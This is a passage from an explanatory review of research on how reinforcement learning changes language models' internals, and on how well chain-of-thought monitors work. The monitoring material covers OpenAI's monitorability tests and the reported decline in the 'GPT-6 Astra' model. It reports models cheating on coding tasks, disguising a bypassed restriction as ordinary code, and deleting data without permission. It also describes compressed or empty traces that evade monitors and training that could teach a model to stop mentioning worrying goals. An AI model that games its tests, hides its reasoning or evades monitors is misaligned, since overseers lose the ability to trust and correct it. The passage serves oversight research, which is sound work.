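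*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzed individual tokens and found that reinforcement learning mostly reorders tokens the base model already favors, at a small number of points where the base model is uncertain. Training only at those points, on the base model's own answers, performed as well as full reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Some of what steering recovers may just be the way answers are presented. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through training with GRPO, using one autoencoder for the starting model and all its checkpoints. The features that grew most corresponded to arithmetic operators, the marks around formulas, and breaks between steps.

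When the team added these features' directions to the starting model, the share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. The share that were correct in any format changed only modestly. After another 2,000 training steps, the share correct in any format rose from 30% to 41%, so longer training improved the reasoning. Venhoff's team graded answers with a language model, which should reduce but may not eliminate the influence of formatting.

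### An old direction with a new effect

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed example of reuse in its study of backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. The reasoning model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate R1's traces, so the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

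The team ran the reasoning model's traces through both that model and its base model. In each model, they found a direction by comparing average activations with those from shortly before the reasoning model backtracked. The best window was about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

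Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding either model's direction to the base model did not make it backtrack. The base model's direction did not directly raise the probability of "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that the reasoning model learned to use.

This complicates any plan to study the base model once and reuse the results. A researcher could have steered the base model with the direction, seen no backtracking and ruled it out as a cause. That conclusion would be wrong for the trained model, even though the direction is still there. The direction was also active across much of the text, which made it a poor probe for when the model would backtrack. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that work together.

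### How many weights change

Researchers would have more reason to expect their findings about a model to hold after reinforcement learning if the training left most of the network unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% were effectively unchanged. Several of these models were trained on preference data, which is less like RLVR. In the four models trained on their own attempts, 68.5% to 86% of the weights were effectively unchanged, with DeepSeek-R1-Zero at the top of the range. Training on example answers left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

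In two further experiments, the team repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. This produced almost exactly the same model as before, which suggests that the other weights contributed little to the training.

The term "small subnetwork" can be misleading. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, so the 14% that changed in R1-Zero come to about 94 billion. In the models that the team examined layer by layer, the changes were also spread across nearly the whole network. The changes to each weight matrix had almost full rank, so they can't be reduced to adjustments along a few directions.

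Some of the apparent stability comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with limited precision. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), an update disappears if it is smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. If each training step moved the weight by a millionth, it would take dozens of steps in the same direction to change the stored value. The paper cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training entirely in higher precision eliminates the sparsity.

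*The Path Not Taken* (2025) agrees that rounding makes the pattern more visible but argues that rounding isn't the underlying cause. It finds that RLVR tends not to change the weights most important to the pretrained network's structure. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows as training continues, so a short run may understate how many weights a long one would change.

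A small change to a model's weights can have a large effect on its behavior. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers in an adapter, an add-on that modifies a model's existing weights. A Qwen2.5 model trained this way reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, too little to store much new mathematics, so the result is good evidence that the model already had most of what it needed to solve the problems. It also means that an auditor can't use the size of an update to judge how much a model's behavior has changed.

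### Features that appear after training

Reinforcement learning seems to add fewer new features than imitation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of the same base models on the same data by both methods and compared the resulting models using crosscoders. In both cases, the trained models shared most of their features with the base model. Imitation produced many features with specificity scores above 0.8, whereas reinforcement learning produced only a few. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found a similar difference in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Far fewer new heads became important with GRPO than with imitation.

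The few features specific to reinforcement learning were less stable, however. Shi's team listed the 50 most specific features at each checkpoint, and the lists from adjacent checkpoints hardly overlapped until late in training. An auditor who studied only one checkpoint might therefore miss the features that mattered at the next.

The team also found features that were more active in the trained model on questions that only it got right, 50 in one model and 16 in another. Removing them made the trained models fail between 14% and 46% of these questions, and amplifying them in the base models fixed between 12.5% and 56%. These figures probably overstate the features' importance. The base models had got all of these questions wrong, so changing their answers could only help. On a four-option question, switching at random to another option would be right a third of the time.

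Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, found a new feature with a large effect. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools, using a crosscoder that reserved some features for each model. In a test with 40 prompts, amplifying one feature reserved for the trained model increased how often that model named a correct tool by 65 percentage points.

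But tool use was not confined to that feature, since amplifying 38 features that the models shared raised the rate by 62.5 points. The strongest features specific to the trained model seemed to detect the template for a tool call, while shared features held some of the information about which tool to choose. An autoencoder fitted only to the base model would have no separate feature for the new template, so it might miss the template or represent it with older features.

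Researchers also need to be careful about what they call a reasoning feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, inserted a few words associated with such features into text without reasoning. In 22 test configurations, the added words activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features. A feature that responds to the word "therefore" could therefore transfer perfectly to a trained model but reveal very little about how that model reasons.

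### Whether a probe fitted to the base model still works

The most careful test of transfer again uses models trained by imitation. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests. The 450 training prompts included harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. He then applied the probes unchanged to versions of the models trained on R1's traces.

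The test measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probes' AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by no more than about 0.01 on the successors, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 30 to 35 degrees. A probe can still work after such a turn because it measures movement only along its own direction. In a simple geometric model, a 30-degree turn would leave it with cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups. The real probes generally kept more than the geometric model predicted.

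A probe with a stable AUC may not be ready to use, because AUC measures how the probe's scores rank prompts and doesn't depend on the threshold. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. On the imitation-trained successors, the same probes wrongly flagged 38% to 68%. A developer who reused a probe without adjusting its threshold could get many more false alarms.

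Tsatsos also considered models trained only by reinforcement learning, but the available checkpoints had barely changed from the base model. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, so Tsatsos could not use them to test whether a probe still works after a substantial change.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found much more movement in a different model. It compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with GRPO, looking at the direction that separates reasoning questions from factual ones. The old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, though a probe fitted to the trained model still separated the questions perfectly. The information therefore survived, but, as Tsatsos showed, the angle alone doesn't determine how well the old probe would have worked. The questions were also easy to separate, since a classifier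 that only counted words scored 0.99. Because the two sets of checkpoints gave such different results, developers can't infer how far a model's activations have moved just from the fact that it went through reinforcement learning.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed Olmo-3-7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model read a list that paired names with tasks, then some distracting text, and had to recall the task for one name. Its accuracy fell during training, but the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint showed no trend. A refitted probe could therefore be reassuring about what the model represented even as the model's answers got worse. A fixed probe behaved differently from the refitted one across the post-training checkpoints they studied.

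Continued training can also make an old probe useless. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes matched to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Correcting for rotation reversed only about half of the drift. The paper concludes that anyone using probes to monitor a model during training must recalibrate them.

Results with autoencoders are similarly mixed. In earlier work that Tsatsos reviews, an autoencoder fitted to the Mistral-7B base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for one fitted to the chat model. The same approach worked poorly on a small Gemma model. Another study found that features from base models remained relevant in chat models but were active in different patterns.

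### When a working tool gives the wrong impression

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe, then showed them boards that could never occur in a real game. Probes distinguished these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, but the models kept choosing ordinary moves. Even an accurate probe can therefore mislead an overseer, who might have expected the models to react to the impossible boards.

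The same study shows how training can rearrange information without adding any. Nagar and Tan could extract the same concepts before and after training, but different ones dominated afterward. In a middle layer of the largest model, information about whose turn it was became much less prominent, while information about the stage of the game became much more prominent. Strategic ideas such as forks, where a player threatens to win in two ways, remained weakly represented.

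The risk for oversight is that reinforcement learning could connect features the base model already has without changing their meanings. Suppose a base coding model has one feature that is active when a test leaves out a case and another that is active when the model writes a fixed answer into a program, and the first rarely triggers the second. Rewarding programs that pass the test could strengthen this connection. An autoencoder fitted to the base model might still describe each feature correctly, but a list of features wouldn't show that the first now often triggers the second. To discover this, researchers would have to change the first feature in the trained model and see whether the second responds.

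Reuse is therefore a good reason to try an existing tool on a newly trained model, but developers still need to test it there. Tsatsos's probes needed only 450 labeled prompts, so a developer could check a probe's ranking and threshold at several points in a training run. Checking what a feature causes is harder because researchers have to intervene in each version of the model and measure its behavior.

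The existing studies also cover only a small part of the relevant range of models and tasks. Most of the models trained by reinforcement learning had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and practiced mainly mathematics or narrow tasks. Venhoff's team studied models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the comparison with R1-Zero covered a much larger model but examined only its weights. Developers of frontier models have the checkpoints needed to test whether probes and features survive longer training on agent tasks, where misreading the model's internals could matter much more.

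## What developers and government testers report about frontier models

OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users, so outside researchers can't run most of the tests they use on open models. Evidence about frontier systems therefore comes mainly from the developers and a few testers they give special access. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its models' reasoning traces were fairly informative and that reinforcement learning had done them little harm. In September 2026, it reported that the traces had become substantially less informative, and some of the causes it has since identified have nothing to do with reinforcement learning.

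### OpenAI's 2025 evaluations

The December 2025 study by OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations, run in 24 test environments, that measure how well a monitor can work out what a model did. They use three designs:

- An intervention evaluation changes a task, for instance by adding a hint, and asks the monitor whether the change influenced the model's answer.
- A process evaluation uses a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and asks which steps the model took.
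- An outcome-property evaluation asks the monitor to predict something that the testers can check for themselves, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the evaluations, also introduced a score called g-mean². In its basic form it is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating runs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because if only 1% of runs involve cheating, a monitor that flags nothing is right 99% of the time.

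Intervention evaluations need to correct for answers the model would have given anyway, which is why Xiong's team used a more complicated formula for hints. They are also sensitive to chance, because if a hint hardly affects the answers to a question, most of its apparent effect is noise that no monitor could explain. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released much of the test data and a filter that makes the scores less sensitive to such cases.

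Most of the frontier models that OpenAI tested were fairly monitorable. Monitors did better with longer traces, and in almost every environment a monitor that read the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final output. One clear exception was Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can spot reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low. A model can agree with someone without reasoning about it first, so its trace may show a monitor little.

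OpenAI then tracked monitorability through two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps, as Xiong's team later found in small models, and then changed little. OpenAI's explanation was that rewarding only results puts no direct pressure on the trace and favors reasoning that helps the model reach the answer. It noted that limits on length, indirect pressure from the reward or random noise in the updates could still reduce monitorability. OpenAI described the result as two data points and did not rule out a decline in much larger runs.

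The same study gave an early indication that pretraining might matter more. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A larger network does more computation for every token, so more of its thinking can happen outside the text. OpenAI found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasons little with a smaller one that reasons more, and get a system that was easier to monitor and almost as capable. OpenAI called the sacrifice this involves a "monitorability tax". The comparison was rough, since OpenAI trained each model only once and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend.

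OpenAI also found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning about follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", especially if the original trace was short. Monitors that saw only the model's replies to these questions improved less, because the models were less forthcoming in what they told the user.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it was the company's most capable widely available model. OpenAI warned in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on safety and capability tests released with the model, gives the measurements. In the most informative tests for this question, nobody encouraged Astra to evade its monitor,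 which was GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests used the 2025 evaluations and some newer environments.

| What the monitor read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| The trace | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| Actions and final outputs | Consistently higher |
| The trace, actions and outputs | Generally lower |

Most of the decline in the first row came from Astra writing less. Its traces were shorter, often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. Empty traces alone can lower the score considerably. As a hypothetical example, suppose a monitor catches 80% of cheating runs that have a readable trace and none of those that don't, and correctly clears 95% of honest runs. If the share of cheating runs with empty traces rises from 5% to 30%, the score falls from about 0.72 to about 0.53, even though the remaining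 traces are as informative as before.

This effect was especially strong at the "medium" reasoning setting, where Astra wrote much less than Sol. In three environments, including one with impossible programming tasks, most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared long traces of equal length. A developer could therefore make the model somewhat easier to monitor by making it write more, if the model used the extra space to record what it was doing.

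Trace length didn't explain everything. On health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion. Its final answers still acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. On the impossible programming tasks, Astra's short traces tended to present a workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol's more openly described bypassing a restriction. OpenAI thought the wording was consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, which Pachocki worried about in his essay on alignment, but didn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

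The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, read some of Astra's raw reasoning. It could generally follow the reasoning, but the style was more compressed than in earlier models and included more unclear phrases. AISI expected that some, but not all, of these phrases would make sense to a reader who knew the context. It also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became harder to read later in long tasks. The style seems closer to the workplace jargon in o3's traces than to a private language. OpenAI reported no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside unrelated text.

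Astra behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which is one reason OpenAI felt able to release it. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks based on real coding work by OpenAI's employees, an automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But a drop in flags is harder to interpret when a model has become less monitorable. If the monitor had caught all of Sol's misbehavior and only half of Astra's, the true counts would have been 73 for Sol and 68 for Astra. That is probably too pessimistic, because much of this misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, is visible in a model's actions. The problem is worse for quieter misbehavior, because a model's deliberately poor safety research may look like the result of honest mistakes.

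### Half an hour of mathematics without writing

The system card includes AISI's measurement of Astra's no-CoT capability, meaning what it can do without writing out any reasoning. AISI gave models competition mathematics problems and estimated each model's "time horizon", which is how long humans need to solve problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's no-CoT time horizon was 30.9 minutes, nearly nine times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes.

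AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the estimate, since Astra could have recalled the answers to any problems in its training data. OpenAI found a similar trend in its own tests. When it prevented Astra from reasoning, the model could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. Requiring an immediate answer keeps a model from moving its working into a tool call or the answer itself. Contamination could also affect some of these tasks, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

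Astra doesn't refute the necessity argument that Korbak and colleagues made in 2025, but that argument now applies to fewer tasks. Astra may be able to settle on a plan before its first token where Sol would have had to write the plan out.

Half an hour of competition mathematics isn't equivalent to half an hour of other work. Many dangerous tasks involve reading files, trying things and reacting to the results, which leaves a record of actions even if the model writes no reasoning between them. AISI did not complete tests of Astra's monitorability on such tasks and made no claim about how monitorable the model was overall. OpenAI doesn't plan to let users turn off Astra's reasoning completely, but that is only a partial safeguard because the model sometimes leaves its reasoning trace nearly empty.

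### Why the traces became less informative

In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the release, Pachocki described chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's main way of checking whether alignment training had worked, and said the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He noted that even at its best, the method could cover only the capability that written reasoning adds, not tendencies that a model could act on without it. He gave three reasons for the decline: better pretraining has made models smarter without written reasoning, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and their reasoning is increasingly mixed with communication that developers have to supervise.

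The evidence for the first of these, stronger pretraining, became clearer in November with OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The study measured monitorability indirectly, through no-CoT capability and how well a model can control what its trace looks like. It found that models did more without written reasoning when their base models had lower perplexity, meaning those base models predicted text better. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation and asked every leading developer to publish its own figures.

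Better prediction could have this effect because human text often gives a problem and then its answer with the working left out. To predict the answer well, a network has to compute as much of the missing working as it can before the next token. Developers also want lower perplexity from pretraining, because it usually comes with greater general ability. If this explanation is right, a developer can't avoid the loss by being careful during reinforcement learning, because the base model can already skip steps.

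A change in architecture may have added to the problem. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its models so that they can think for longer before producing each token. Draganover cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs some of its layers repeatedly. This technique, called recurrent depth, relaxes the limit on sequential steps per token that the necessity argument relies on. As a simplified example, suppose a calculation needs 2,400 sequential steps and each layer can do one. A network with 60 layers needs at least 40 tokens to finish it, but only 10 if it runs all its layers four times per token.

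It is unclear how much of Astra's decline this explains. In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture did not account for the model's increased control over its traces. It didn't say the same about the model's capability without a chain of thought, and its November study found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a trace. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, Understanding AI reports, had raised concerns about models gaining a new capacity to conceal their thinking. The three included Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the 2025 monitorability paper's first two authors. OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and not for raising safety concerns, but the researchers disputed its account.

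Supervised communication is a different problem, because training a model's messages may also change its private reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the reasoning traces from users, mainly so that nobody would feel pressure to train them to look presentable. Keeping the traces separate was fairly easy while a model reasoned first and answered afterward. Current agents write messages to people and other AIs, call tools, and return to reasoning within one task. Developers have to train the messages to be honest and polite, and the same network writes the private reasoning in between. Small experiments have shown that training on outputs can change traces, and this has many more chances to happen in agents. Pachocki named supervised communication as a cause but did not estimate the size of its effect.

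The remaining candidates are effects of training. Models have become better at shaping their written reasoning when asked, and OpenAI found that Astra's ability to do this grew during reinforcement learning, which it had not seen in previous models. The November study found more generally that reinforcement learning can increase this control, as can training on text written by other models. The second finding is a measured example of a concern Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2023, that models would increasingly learn from machine-written text. A developer who trains a new model on an older model's output may pass on habits of presentation along with useful knowledge.

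OpenAI described both measures as imperfect. They test whether a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning and whether it can disguise that reasoning, but a model with these abilities may not use them. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, a business publication, models with more control over their reasoning traces were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests. OpenAI still concluded that together the measures indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

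None of these reports measures how much each cause contributed to Astra's decline. That would require training versions of Astra that differed in only one respect, such as the architecture, which would be extremely expensive at this scale. But the pretraining result alone is enough to show that sharpening doesn't guarantee monitorability. Suppose a developer pretrains a better base model that can already answer many hard questions directly, then uses reinforcement learning that only makes its correct answers more frequent. If the reward depends only on the answer, a correct answer with an empty trace gets the same reward as one with a full explanation. The trained model could pass every sampling test for sharpening, write only in clear English, and still give a monitor much less information than its predecessor did. Yu and colleagues saw a small version of this in puzzles that their model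 could solve without reasoning.

Pachocki thought developers might recover some of what they had lost, for instance by combining written reasoning with monitors that read a network's internal activity. OpenAI said in the system card that it would not accept further degradation beyond some limit unless it had another way to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it did not specify the limit. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Testing during training should at least help it find out which stage causes the degradation.

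### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

In some training runs, OpenAI didn't correctly carry out its policy of leaving reasoning traces unsupervised. In 2026 the company built a system to detect whether rewards had depended on a model's reasoning. It ran the system on past training and found that some of the language models that graded answers had also had access to the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

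OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Seeing the trace made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability stayed about the same through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, a faster version, and found no change in its monitorability score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

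Redwood Research read a draft and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which mostly agreed with OpenAI. Redwood judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. It estimated, very roughly, a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning worrying goals.

The review's remaining doubts came from the scale of frontier training. OpenAI had found that a grader that saw the traces agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders without traces agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If the two graders without traces disagreed 3% of the time, the comparison could easily miss an effect on 1% of the scores. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. At that scale, even an effect on 1% of the attempts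 that the faulty grader scored would reach as many as 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more than the total in most published experiments on how training damages monitorability.

A rare effect could also leave the monitorability score unchanged. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish, which would require no new ability, and still describe its ordinary reasoning as openly as before. Monitors would probably still catch it planning a harmful action, but its developers would have lost an early sign that something was wrong with its goals. OpenAI had deliberately put pressure on traces in other experiments and saw little change, even though nearly all of them had more affected attempts than the accident. Redwood found these experiments persuasive for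 the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but not for rare admissions like this one.

Redwood warned against focusing only on accidents of this kind, because training on the outputs of earlier models, or pressure on answers that spills over into the reasoning, might matter more than grading a small share of traces. It also noted that Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale, exposing the reasoning to graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.
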